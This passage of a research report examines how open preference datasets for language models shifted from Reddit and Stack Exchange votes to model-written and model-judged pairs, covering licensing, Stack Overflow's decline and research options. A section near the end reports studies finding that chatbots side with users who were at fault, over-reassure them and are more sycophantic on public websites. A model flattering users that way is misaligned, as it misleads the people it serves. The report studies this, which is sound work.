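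None of the 18 subreddits specialises in programming or mathematics. Stack Exchange covers both heavily, so anyone building a dataset from its votes had plenty of each. Their growth is therefore a change from the Reddit data but not from forum data as a whole.

### Subjects in newer datasets

Djuhera and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to sort each prompt in five datasets into one of 12 kinds of task. The table shows seven of these kinds for four of the datasets and omits the fifth, which contains only code. ORPO is a mixture of 44,218 pairs from other open collections, and UltraMix is the researchers' own selection from all five datasets.

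| Task | Tülu 3 | UltraFeedback | ORPO | HelpSteer2 | UltraMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 38.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 50.8% | 32.7% |
| Mathematics | 16.7% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 3.3% | 19.0% |
| Coding | 12.4% | 13.4% | 8.5% | 5.2% | 20.7% |
| Creative writing | 9.8% | 6.3% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 8.8% |
| Reasoning | 9.1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| Advice seeking | 3.1% | 3.9% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 2.5% |
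| Role playing | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 5.1% | 1.1% |

SHP groups questions by subreddit, which indicates their subject, while these newer categories describe the kind of help the user wants. A tenant's question about whether a landlord may keep a deposit would fall under legaladvice in SHP, but Llama could label it as either information seeking or advice seeking. The low figures for advice therefore don't prove that legal questions have become rare.

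A rough calculation still suggests that food has lost ground. Information seeking and advice seeking together make up 41.4% of Tülu 3's prompts. If all of its food questions fall into those two categories, about 61% of the prompts in them would have to be about food to match SHP's share. That seems unlikely in a general collection with many factual questions.

UltraMix and Tülu 3 can be compared using the same categories. About 81% of UltraMix comes from Tülu 3, so comparing them mostly shows what happens when researchers select pairs to raise test scores. Coding rose from 12.4% in Tülu 3 to 20.7% in UltraMix, partly because the researchers added pairs from the code-only dataset, while advice and role playing both shrank. The researchers put back some information-seeking and reasoning prompts that their filters had removed, but did not do the same for advice. None of their 14 tests measures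 whether a model gives good advice, so a builder who selects data by those scores has no reason to keep advice pairs.

Reddit's voters had a small, indirect influence on this selection because the reward model used to identify sound pairs was trained partly on SHP.

### What chatbot users ask about

Chatbot users' prompts could restore some everyday subjects to open data. The largest public source is *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which was introduced with a million conversations. The researchers gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish the transcripts. An extended release runs to July 2025. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both take some of their prompts from WildChat.

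Published breakdowns of WildChat use other categories still. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), a study of 37,845 conversations, groups how-to advice, tutoring, creative ideas and health under "practical guidance", which would also cover much of SHP's cooking and medical material. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) sorts conversations by purpose, such as search, support, dialogue and humour. The tenant's question could count as search or support.

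Heavy use by a few sources can also distort the totals. More than half of WildChat's 15,000 or so German interactions open with the same request for ten keywords, which suggests that a program or a few users sent them. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring chat logs, shows a cluster of WildChat requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. It also shows a cluster about chemistry in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations released by the team behind Chatbot Arena. WildChat contains more creative writing than LMSYS-Chat-1M. A builder who samples either collection without removing repeated requests may learn more about a few heavy users than about chatbot users in general.

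*Arena Explorer* (Tang, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2025) describes software that sorts Chatbot Arena's prompts into a hierarchy of topics derived from the prompts themselves. These topics give a good view of one collection, but they need not match a subreddit or one of Llama's 12 tasks. Arena also tags prompts for features that can apply to any subject, such as whether they test instruction following.

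Languages other than English have clearly gained ground. Arena (2025) reports that its recent conversations span more than 100 languages and that slightly more than half are in English. Among the preference datasets, Tülu 3 is about 12% non-English, mainly French and German, while UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 are almost entirely English.

SHP, Tülu 3, WildChat and Arena's 2025 release are all public, so a small research group could run one classifier over all four and measure the change in subjects directly.

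### From rival answers to assistant replies

The form of the data has changed more than its subjects. In a forum pair, two people try to help a third, and other people decide who did better. SHP leaves out comments without a net upvote, so even the losing answer is often a reasonable alternative.

In much of the newer data, the rejected answer is one that nobody would defend. The code-only dataset that Djuhera and colleagues studied has more than 55,000 pairs, each with a working program and a copy that the dataset's builders added bugs to. Such pairs, like Olmo 3's pairs of strong and weak answers, are useful for teaching a model to avoid mistakes, but they don't record disagreements between people who each had a reasonable view.

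Forum answers also follow each forum's customs. In changemyview, a user states an opinion and direct replies have to challenge it, so its preference pairs show which of two objections readers found better. In asksciencefiction, people answer questions about a fictional world from inside that world. Replying that a character survived because the writers needed a sequel would break that custom, although a model judge given a general instruction to reward truthfulness might prefer that answer.

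Newer datasets have gained requests that few people would post on a forum, such as to edit a letter, translate a paragraph or play a character. Since people now use chatbots for these things, forum pairs alone would be a poor guide to what users want. In 2023 the Stanford team similarly described SHP's human answers and the machine-written ones in HH-RLHF as complementary. But the human side has stopped growing. SHP's legal and medical answers all predate 2023, and they will go out of date faster than its cooking advice.

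### Communities that prefer different answers

The best evidence that forum users disagree about what makes a good answer comes from ComPRed, a dataset introduced in *ComPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024). It covers 187 subreddits, chosen in groups that discuss similar topics but differ in their values or rules. Just over half of its 1.37 million training pairs come from communities about gender and sexuality, and the rest cover politics (18%), finance (17%), science (12%) and history (2%).

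In the history group, for example, AskHistorians and History receive similar questions, but AskHistorians expects detailed academic answers with sources and History does not. If someone asked both why the Western Roman Empire fell, a lively two-sentence reply might win on History but lose to a long answer with citations on AskHistorians. If a builder pools the votes and drops the subreddits' names, the reward model receives contradictory labels and learns a compromise.

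To test whether keeping subreddit names helps, Kumar and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the pairs twice, once with the subreddit's name in front of each question and once without. In one test question, a user of the subreddit Conservative asked for news sources that are right about 90% of the time. The model trained without names recommended CNN, the *New York Times* and the BBC, among others. The model trained with names suggested *Reason*, *National Review*, Bloomberg and Fox News. The researchers had recruited three annotators for their conservative politics, and all three thought the second answer would get more upvotes in that subreddit. The researchers selected this example, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't show its size.

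On average, adding the subreddit's name modestly improved a reward model's accuracy at predicting votes. The gain was 1.2 percentage points for gender and sexuality, 1.1 for history, 0.8 for politics, 0.3 for finance and 0.1 for science. Accuracy was between 63% and 67% for all five subjects, so most of what the model could predict didn't depend on knowing the community.

The test probably understates the differences, though, because the community can often be guessed from the question. A separate classifier recognised posts from childfree, a subreddit for people who don't want children, with precision and recall above 95%. Subreddit names also helped the language model more when the community was harder to guess. In another test, Kumar and colleagues gave the trained model the name of a random subreddit from the same group. GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers to those written with the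 right name 41% of the time in politics and 48% in finance; 50% would mean that the name made no difference.

Human annotators also favoured the model with names, by 46.5% to 37.1%, with the rest tied. The gap was widest for the Conservative subreddit, at 50.6% to 27.6%, while the results for history were mixed. The annotators were guessing what other people would upvote, and each of the eight subreddits had only about 30 questions. Still, the results fit the earlier evidence that one community's taste may not carry over to another.

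ComPRed uses a copy of Reddit from April 2023, the month the company announced its new API terms. Its builders describe that copy as the last licensed public Reddit dataset. They also acknowledge that labels linking preferences to communities could help someone infer users' beliefs or interests. This privacy risk is greatest for the communities on gender and sexuality, whose tastes are also among those a general model is most likely to miss.

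### What an open-licence filter keeps

Builders who use only openly licensed text to avoid legal risk also change the mix of subjects, even unintentionally. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of text from 30 sources whose licences let anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. The collection is for the first stage of training, not for preferences, but it shows which forums remain under this restriction.

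| Forum source | Collected | After cleaning | Share of cleaned total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 103.7 GB | 89.7 GB | 4.9% |
| GitHub discussions | 54.7 GB | 40.4 GB | 2.2% |
| Ubuntu chat logs | 6.3 GB | 5.3 GB | 0.3% |
| Whole collection | 7,557.9 GB | 1,838.3 GB | 100% |

Two of the three sources are about software, and the third includes Stack Overflow. Programmers have a long tradition of open licensing, which cooks and tenants lack. Foodista, a recipe site that does use an open licence, contributes 0.08 GB, less than a thousandth of the text from Stack Exchange. Reddit is not among the sources, and Kandpal and colleagues rejected Hacker News, a technology forum, because its comments have no open licence. Patents make up 36% of the cleaned collection.

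Kandpal and colleagues found signs that this selection affects what a model learns. They trained identical small models on the Common Pile and on other collections. The Common Pile model did well on tests of scientific and academic knowledge, but on three tests of common sense it did clearly worse than models trained on unlicensed web text. The researchers cite other work showing that one of those tests depends heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports. The Common Pile mostly lacks such text, which they reasonably suggest may explain the result.

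Small differences in licensing rules can exclude a whole forum. KL3M, a similar collection, excludes text under CC BY-SA, the licence on Stack Exchange posts, and as a result consists almost entirely of government documents. The Common Pile includes CC BY-SA text but excludes text written by language models, because it is unclear who may license the output of a model trained on unlicensed data. Applied to preference data, the Common Pile's rule would allow Stack Exchange votes and exclude UltraFeedback, much as LLM-jp's rule does.

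Access rules can remove subjects from a dataset even when the licence allows their use. Stack Exchange's site-by-site data dumps leave out closed sites, such as the one for Windows Phone. The new files also lack many questions found in older dumps. Kandpal and colleagues therefore used copies that volunteers had uploaded in December 2024 and filled the gaps from the last official release. They kept Stack Exchange's order of answers, with the accepted answer first and the others ranked by votes. The text therefore reflects part of the community's judgment, even without scores.

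### Humour, dissent and minority norms

Open data may not have lost much humour. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* found humour relatively uncommon in every language group it studied in WildChat, but SHP has no subreddit for jokes either, so moving from SHP to chatbot prompts may have changed little. Researchers can also still obtain votes on jokes. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) assembled 76 million upvotes on 384,000 jokes, along with votes on short stories, Stack Overflow answers and other texts.

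Spangher and colleagues give a better reason to worry about model judges. They compared models that predict people's choices using only written criteria and automatic checks with models that also learn from the texts and choices themselves. The criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. They worked less well for community votes than for decisions by editors, judges and other gatekeepers.

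Most builders of synthetic data give their judge written criteria, so they may lose the part of a community's taste that nobody has managed to write down. Creative writing seems the most vulnerable to this loss. The finding for humour is less clear, because Spangher and colleagues also describe it as a field where people can largely explain their preferences.

Dissent is harder to assess. None of Llama's 12 task categories covers debate, so the labels can't show whether newer datasets contain less debate than the 41,646 pairs from changemyview. Forum data also underrepresented unpopular views. SHP's minimum score excludes any answer that most voters disliked, even as the less preferred answer in a pair. ComPRed records one collective preference for each pair, as if each community's members agreed. The forum data therefore captured mainly disagreement between communities, and much less of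 the dissent within them.

ComPRed has 42,047 training pairs from asktransgender and 27,759 from actuallesbians, which gives a sense of how much data on minority norms is at stake. Anyone with an account can vote in these communities, so the votes don't come only from the groups themselves. But a proportional sample of annotators includes few people from any small group, and most of the synthetic datasets include none as judges. It is still an open question whether models trained on the newer data serve such communities worse, and ComPRed's test prompts would be a good place to start investigating it.

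## How much of the shift did the restrictions cause?

The restrictions are probably the main reason open datasets contain few Reddit votes cast after early 2023. They explain much less of the move to answers that models write and judge, because dataset builders would have had technical and financial reasons for it even if both forums had stayed open. The restrictions probably mattered little on Stack Exchange. Its votes are still easy to get, but programmers have almost stopped asking new questions on Stack Overflow, its largest site.

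### The order of events

| Date | Change at the forums or in AI | Open preference dataset | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | ChatGPT released (November) | HH-RLHF | Hired annotators |
| Early 2023 | GPT-4 released (March) | SHP | Reddit voters |
| April 2023 | Reddit announces new API terms | OpenAssistant | Volunteers |
| May to July 2023 | Pushshift loses access, Stack Exchange pauses its data dump, Reddit starts charging | None listed | |
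| October 2023 | | UltraFeedback | GPT-4 |
| November 2023 | | HelpSteer | Hired annotators |
| June 2024 | | HelpSteer2 | Hired annotators |
| July 2024 | Stack Exchange adds its login and no-training condition | None listed | |
| November 2024 | | Tülu 3 | GPT-4o |
| 2025 | Reddit requires approval for all API use (November) | Skywork-Reward-V2 | A few people, then models |

The dates fit the claim that the restrictions caused the shift, but they don't show whether the restrictions or the release of GPT-4, the judge that made UltraFeedback possible, mattered more. DagsHub hosts a copy of SHP's documentation dated 1 March 2023, seven weeks before Reddit announced its new terms, and UltraFeedback followed about six months after the announcement. GPT-4 came out only five weeks before the announcement, so builders gained a capable model judge and lost easy access to Reddit at almost the same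 time.

Stack Exchange offers a better test because, for 15 months after Reddit's announcement, except during the pause in 2023, anyone could download its data dump without promising not to train on it. If Reddit's terms had been the main problem, builders could have switched to Stack Exchange, which also has sites about cooking, law and academic life. Meta used over a million Stack Exchange pairs for Llama 2 in July 2023, but UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 took their labels from neither forum. The test isn't perfect, because the pause may have made builders doubt that the dump would stay available.

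### What dataset builders say

ELI5, a 2019 collection of Reddit questions and scored answers, is the dataset whose loss is most clearly attributed to a site's terms. Hugging Face's *ELI5* page has a warning that Reddit's changed API terms made the source data unavailable. Yacine Jernite, one of the dataset's creators, added the warning in *Add warning about unavailability of source data*. The loss covers about 559,000 questions.

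Other builders give different reasons for their choices. Wang and colleagues dropped Reddit because its votes trained a worse reward model than Stack Exchange's. The LLM-jp team rejected datasets because of AI companies' contract terms, not a forum's. The UltraFeedback, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 teams are not known to have named a forum's terms as their reason for using models.

The lack of documentation citing the restrictions is weak evidence that they had little effect, because a team that drops a planned Reddit dataset after talking to a lawyer publishes nothing explaining why. The restrictions could have prevented several successors to SHP without any evidence of this appearing in existing datasets.

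The terms restricted permission to use the data more than access to it. Source Cooperative, a site that hosts public datasets, offers an archive of Reddit posts and comments from June 2005 to December 2025, with no licence specified. A hobbyist can build preference pairs from it now. A university or company that wants to publish the pairs under its own name has more to lose, so the restrictions probably deter the institutions best able to document and maintain a dataset.

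### Stack Overflow's shrinking supply

Forum votes also became scarcer because programmers took their questions elsewhere. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) report that Stack Overflow posts, including both questions and answers, fell from about 60,000 a week to 40,000 within six months of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. To estimate how much of this fall ChatGPT caused, they compared the site with four others that ChatGPT should have affected less.

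Two of the comparison sites were Stack Exchange's forums for university and research mathematics, a subject ChatGPT then handled badly. The others were the Russian version of Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT. The model for the number of posts on site $p$ in week $t$ is

$$\log(\text{Posts}_{p,t}) = \alpha_p + \lambda_t + \beta \cdot \text{Treated}_{p,t} + \epsilon_{p,t}$$

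Here $\alpha_p$ accounts for each site's usual size and $\lambda_t$ for anything that affected every site that week, such as a holiday. $\text{Treated}$ is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, and $\epsilon$ is the remaining error. $\beta$ measures the change that Stack Overflow did not share with the other sites. The estimate was −0.163, or 15% fewer posts (1 − e^−0.163) on average over the six months. By the end of April 2023 the gap had grown to about 25%.

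del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors treat 25% as a minimum, since ChatGPT probably drew some users from the comparison sites too. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* reports similar figures for questions alone, with an average fall of 14.09% that reached 27.88% by May 2023. Both estimates cover a period before contributors noticed that the June data dump was missing, and more than a year before Stack Exchange added its no-training condition. The restrictions can't have caused that part of the decline.

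The fall in posting reduced the signals that dataset builders use. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) reports that the number of questions with an accepted answer dropped 26%, from 212,775 to 157,187, between the periods it compared before and after ChatGPT's release. However, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no change in how many upvotes and downvotes each post received in its first five weeks, though there were fewer posts to vote on.

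The decline has since gone much further. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports these counts from the Data Explorer, Stack Exchange's public tool for querying its own database:

| Period | New questions | Change from the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 | |

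Stack Overflow (2017) once put a typical day at over 8,000 questions. In July 2026 the average was 47.

Press figures for the same months disagree, mostly because of deleted questions. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gives 3,862 questions for December 2025, while the Data Explorer results that PPC Land reports give 3,314. The usual query counts only questions that still exist, so a month's total falls as moderators and users delete posts. Deletions probably also explain why *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, which uses the site's official API, has 1,346 questions for July 2026 instead of 1,442. The query that jpluimers (2026) published in *Stack Overflow's forum is dead thanks to AI* includes deleted questions, so its totals are higher. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* reports about 300 questions a month in early 2026. That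 figure probably covers only the first few days of January, since the full month had 2,910.

The decline began before ChatGPT, with annual questions falling by 29% between 2018 and 2022. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, adds that the moderators' strike of 2023 and later changes to the rules on AI content disrupted the site, so AI can't account for the whole decline after 2022. The company's data policies may have contributed. *Productivity gain, community strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) describes contributors' concerns about attribution, compensation and trust in response to Stack Overflow's AI ventures, and some contributors may have left for those reasons. Still, a programmer who needs help with code has little reason to care about a tick box on a bulk download, and the steepest fall, in 2025, fits the spread of AI coding tools better than it fits the data policies.

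Stack Overflow now gets too few new questions to matter much to a dataset builder. Wang and colleagues got about 15 million pairs from the whole Stack Exchange network, and Stack Overflow alone has about 24 million questions, so a question yields at most 0.62 pairs on average. At that rate, all the questions from the first seven months of 2026 would yield fewer than 8,000 pairs, compared with 340,025 in UltraFeedback.

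The shortage explains why builders can't get many recent judgments about programming. But the old votes are still available, so it doesn't explain why so many builders stopped using the millions they already had.

### Harder questions and machine-assisted answers

The remaining questions are also less typical of what people used to ask. Knowledge at Wharton describes a working paper in which Neha Sharma and Simin Li examined about 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023. They called a question novel if its topic tags had never appeared together before. After ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or about 10,669 a month, while novel questions rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month, which offset about a sixth of the fall.

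*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) followed the change to 2025, using an AI model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total to 6.7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. But the total was shrinking rapidly. If these shares held across the whole site, advanced questions fell from roughly 16,700 a month in 2022 to 1,800 in December 2025, a drop of nearly 90%, and basic questions fell even more.

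The answers themselves may also no longer be written entirely by humans. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) compared the year before ChatGPT's release with the year after. People who had mostly answered questions wrote fewer answers, while people who had mostly asked questions answered more. The second group's answers came to resemble those that GPT-3.5 gave to the same questions, and the people asking accepted a smaller share of them than before. Stack Overflow bans AI-written posts, but anyone who builds a dataset from recent votes may still be collecting human judgments of text that a model helped write.

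Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, studied Stack Overflow and Reddit's developer communities up to March 2023 and found an effect of ChatGPT on activity only at Stack Overflow. Han and colleagues also cite evidence that Reddit had no comparable decline, perhaps because people go there for company as well as answers. A shortage of new posts therefore can't explain why open datasets lack recent Reddit votes.

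### Better-fitting answers and cheaper judges

Builders have a technical reason to stop using forum votes even when the votes are free. A reward model has to compare answers written by the language model. If a chatbot answers every cooking question with a polite paragraph, two of its answers might differ only in the oven temperature, while a pair of Reddit comments might consist of a joke and a three-line tip. A reward model trained on such Reddit pairs learns to tell jokes from tips, which doesn't help much in choosing between the chatbot's two answers.

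Direct preference optimisation has a similar problem. If the model would rarely write either answer in a pair, much of the training goes into answers its users are unlikely to see. This is why Lambert's textbook favours comparisons between answers from the model being trained or a closely related one.

OpenAI's contractors and Anthropic's annotators were already comparing models' answers in 2022, before either forum changed its terms, and Anthropic used forum votes only for a first stage of training. Cui and colleagues had Reddit votes when they built UltraFeedback, but adding these and other human judgments to the training data barely improved their reward model on an independent test. Wang and colleagues showed that votes help more when a team has few other judgments, but a team that can pay for GPT-4's judgments now has enough.

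Cost is more likely than fit to explain why models now judge answers as well as write them. Fit explains why they write the answers, but people can compare machine-written answers well, as HelpSteer's annotators did. Skywork puts the cost of a human label at $0.10 to $0.70. At its launch in 2023, GPT-4 cost $30 per million tokens (words or parts of words) read and $60 per million written, so a comparison that involved reading 1,500 tokens and writing 200 would have cost about 6 cents. At GPT-4o's late-2024 prices of $2.50 and $10, it would have cost about half a cent. For 100,000 comparisons, a builder would then have paid $10,000 to $70,000 for people, or $575 for GPT-4o.

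Forum votes are cheaper than annotators or model judges, so price can't be why builders gave them up. But builders can't get forum votes on demand. A builder with 100,000 answers from a new model can have GPT-4o judge them immediately, but can't ask Reddit's users to vote on them. Once builders wanted judgments of their own models' answers, they had to choose between annotators and model judges, and model judges were far cheaper.

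### Did Reddit's changes drive voters away?

The restrictions could also have changed the forums themselves. When Reddit began charging for its API in July 2023, Apollo and several other apps shut down, and many of their users threatened to leave. *Reddit Rehab* (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they did. Reddit doesn't reveal which app a person uses, so the researchers identified 9,125 people who had posted in subreddits for six of the apps, then followed their activity across Reddit from January to November 2023.

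On 30 June, the day before the shutdown, 331 of these people made their last comment, compared with about six on an average day earlier in the year. The number active each day fell by 22% between the four months before the protests and the four months after the shutdown. Their daily comments fell by 16%, which suggests that the heaviest commenters were more likely to stay. Daily activity fell by 45% among those who had publicly threatened to leave.

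The effect on Reddit as a whole was too small to detect. In the ten subreddits most popular with the app users, the average number of daily active users fell from about 127,200 to 126,700, well within normal variation. A small effect is expected because the app users were a small share of Reddit's users. Apollo claimed about 900,000 daily users, and Waltenberger and colleagues estimate that the other apps together had about as many. If 22% of them left, Reddit lost about 400,000 of its 73 million daily users, or 0.5%.

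Votes might have changed more than that, because these apps appealed to Reddit's keenest users. If the people who left voted ten times as often as everyone else, about 5% of votes would have been lost. The ten subreddits are also large and cover general topics such as news and sport, so a small specialist community could have lost several of its best contributors without affecting the totals. But nothing suggests that the departures substantially changed whose preferences Reddit's votes record.

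### A separate judgment for each forum

The restrictions are probably the main cause of the gap in recent Reddit votes. The site stayed busy and kept most of its voters, so it still produced the kind of data used to build datasets like SHP. ELI5's page lists the API terms as the cause, and anyone publishing a new Reddit dataset would now need Reddit's written permission. The restrictions were probably only a small cause of the switch to model-written answers and model judges. If Reddit had kept its old terms, dataset builders would most likely still have gotten most of their data from models and used newer Reddit votes as a supplement, as Cui and colleagues used SHP.

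For Stack Exchange, the restrictions look like a minor cause of both changes. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow had already halved, from 60,000 to 30,000, in the two years to May 2024, before the no-training condition existed. Volunteers still publish the whole network's data, most recently in Stack Exchange Community's 91.6-gigabyte *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025). Wang and colleagues also published their work on the network's votes after the condition took effect. The condition may put off cautious institutions, but removing it would give them very few new votes on programming. The network's smaller sites are harder to judge because these counts cover only Stack Overflow. If people still ask and vote on the cooking or law sites as they used to, the condition could matter more there.

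## What can independent alignment researchers still do?

Independent researchers can still train reward models, test new chatbots against forum users' judgments and rerun most published experiments, if someone has already saved the posts. They can no longer count on collecting recent judgments from Reddit and sharing them with other teams. Licensing restrictions have hindered research on Stack Exchange votes much less.

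| Research | Blocked | Harder | Unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward models | Publishing new Reddit pairs without permission | Using recent Reddit votes at all | Training on existing datasets, Stack Exchange archives and commissioned judgments |
| Comparing models with community judgments | From March 2027, collecting verdicts through Reddit's API without an agreement | Testing models on recent disputes | Testing new models on saved posts |
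| Auditing whose values a dataset carries | Inferring Reddit users' sensitive traits under its rules | Learning about voters through surveys | Examining the labels, or the profiles in documented datasets |
| Reproducing published results | Rebuilding ELI5 from its original source | Repeating a Reddit study with new posts | Rerunning an analysis on published text |

### Training reward models

A student can download SHP today and train a reward model on it without asking Reddit, but would need Reddit's written permission to build a similar dataset from this year's votes.

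European universities have a legal right to mine public threads, but data protection law limits how they use that right. *PETLP* (Oh, Vrakas and colleagues, 2025), a guide to handling social media data lawfully, uses Reddit as its example. Researchers have to assess the privacy risks before they collect anything, update the assessment as the project changes, and show that each item serves a stated purpose, so they can't copy whole subreddits in case some posts prove useful. This requirement is hard to meet for a general reward model, which can learn from almost any thread. Removing usernames isn't enough to make the data anonymous, because people's communities and commenting habits can still identify them.

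Independent researchers have more room to work with Stack Exchange data. The preference collection that Spangher and colleagues released in October 2026 includes bounties from Stack Overflow and the network's mathematics site. A user who wants a better answer can offer their own reputation points and award them to the answer they choose. The collection has 23,498 answers to bountied questions on Stack Overflow, of which 7,103 won, and 23,972 on the mathematics site, of which 8,503 won. The losing answers address the same questions as the winners, so a model can't identify the winners just by learning which topics attract bounties.

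One person chooses which answer gets a bounty, working to a deadline and able to see the votes. That choice is weak evidence of what the community thinks, but the person making it was willing to give something up for a good answer.

A more serious flaw in the mathematics site's votes is that earlier answers tend to score higher. The team could measure this because the data dump numbers posts in order. In 411,604 pairs of answers to the same question, the earlier answer had the higher score 67.3% of the time, or 76.4% when the scores differed by at least five points. The longer answer had the higher score only 52.9% of the time. Part of the earlier answers' advantage could be deserved, since some people who answer quickly may also answer well. But a program could match the votes about two-thirds of the time just by choosing the earlier answer, so anyone who trains on these votes has to allow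 for answer order.

The team also used signals like these to compare written criteria with models that learn from people's choices. Programs that checked things like formulas scored at most 0.55 at predicting which mathematics answers the askers had accepted, on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). Written criteria applied by a language model, such as whether every step follows, scored about 0.65. When the criteria and the model trained on choices favoured different answers, the trained model picked the accepted answer 1.4 times as often as the criteria did. Synthetic preference data would be a poor basis for this experiment because its judge usually works from written criteria already.

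### Comparing chatbots with Reddit's verdicts

Research on sycophancy relies on forum judgments as a human baseline. On the subreddit r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Commenters answer "YTA" if they think the writer is at fault and "NTA" if not, and readers vote on the comments.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, built a test called ELEPHANT partly from these verdicts. They took 2,000 posts in which the top comment blamed the writer and 2,000 in which it didn't. The posts came from two earlier collections, published in 2020 and 2024, and they fetched the top comments through Reddit's API. In one post, the writer had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because a park had no bins. The top comment blamed the writer, saying that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o cleared the writer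 and praised the intention to clean up.

On average, the eight models tested cleared the writer in 42% of the cases where Reddit had assigned blame, with a range of 18% to 65%. The scoring was lenient, since any admission of wrongdoing in a model's longer answers counted as agreement with Reddit. ELEPHANT also includes 3,027 personal questions with human answers, taken from earlier studies. On these questions, the models offered emotional reassurance 76% of the time, compared with 22% for people, and accepted the user's framing of the problem 90% of the time, compared with 60% for people.

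The 42% figure measures disagreement with Reddit, where the top comment can be harsh or owe its place to herding. Its advantage is that the commenters aren't the people being flattered. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the sycophantic model again. A researcher who asked only the people being flattered might therefore conclude that the most sycophantic models were the best.

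ELEPHANT's saved posts remain useful for testing newer models. In November 2026, *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) reused them to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The test used 1,000 posts whose writers Reddit users had blamed, and 1,000 pairs of posts about the same conflict. Each pair had an original post, whose writer Reddit users had cleared, and a version told from the perspective of the person at fault. A model that cleared the narrator in both versions was siding with whoever told the story.

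The researchers sent the same prompts to each company's API, which developers use, and to its public chat website. The websites were generally more sycophantic. The odds of a sycophantic answer were up to 7.56 times as high on the website, so if half of the API's answers were sycophantic, about 88% of the website's would be. On the paired conflicts, however, DeepSeek's website was less sycophantic than its API, clearing both sides in 43% of pairs compared with 82.3%.

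Klem and Peters needed no new data from Reddit because an earlier team had published the posts. A team starting ELEPHANT now would need Reddit's approval to fetch the comments, but probably not its permission to train, since the team would only be testing models. It would also have to delete its copies when the project ended. The study might still go ahead, but other researchers could not build on it in the same way.

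Lack of access to chatbots as the public uses them may be just as much of an obstacle. Klem and Peters cite a review of 113 sycophancy studies, 96% of which tested models mainly through APIs. If the chatbots behave differently on their websites, those studies' results may not match what the public sees, however good their human baseline was.

### What old posts cannot test

Hardly any verdicts from before 2023 cover questions like whether it was wrong to let a chatbot write a wedding speech, so a test built from older posts can't show how models handle such a question in 2026. It also can't show whether users have since changed their minds about older subjects.

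Models have probably also trained on many of the old posts and their comments. A model that has memorized the top comment can give Reddit's verdict without judging the conflict, and will then seem less sycophantic than it would be with a new user. This is less of a problem for the second version of each paired conflict, because nobody posted that version on Reddit. But ELEPHANT is now public, so later models may have trained on both versions.

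Researchers who have recent posts can check whether a model's memory of its training text is affecting their results. Spangher and colleagues split their data at December 2023, when the training text of their base model, Llama 3.1, ended. Five of their tasks had enough later material for a comparison. The advantage of learning from people's choices over following written criteria differed by 0.005 between old and new items, well within the margin of error. A researcher who has only posts from before 2023 cannot run this check on any current model, because it requires posts written after the model's training text ended.

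One advantage of old data is that people almost certainly wrote it, whereas recent forum posts may contain chatbot text. A team that wants human judgments of human answers might choose posts from 2022 even if Reddit reopened its API.

### Auditing whose values a dataset carries

The restrictions have limited this kind of research less than one might expect, because the forums never published who cast each vote. The restrictions mainly rule out inferring users' politics or health from their posts. Oh and colleagues add that courts in Europe apply stricter protection whenever data makes it possible to infer a protected trait, even if the inference would be wrong.

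Researchers can still audit the judgments in preference datasets. Cheng and colleagues applied ELEPHANT's measures to existing datasets and found that the labels reward sycophantic answers. This kind of audit needs only the answers and the labels. It can show that a dataset rewards sycophancy, but not whether that preference comes from most annotators or from a few prolific ones.

To study individual people's preferences, researchers need several judgments from each person, linked by a pseudonym. Community Alignment is the best open dataset for this. Zhang and colleagues report that its median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. HH-RLHF doesn't link judgments to annotators, so nobody can trace its preferences back to particular people.

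### Reproducing published results

Anyone can rerun an analysis if the dataset includes the text it used. A reader who doubts the accuracy of Stanford's SteamSHP models can train new ones on the same Reddit pairs. But to check whether the result holds for last month's votes, the reader would have to collect them.

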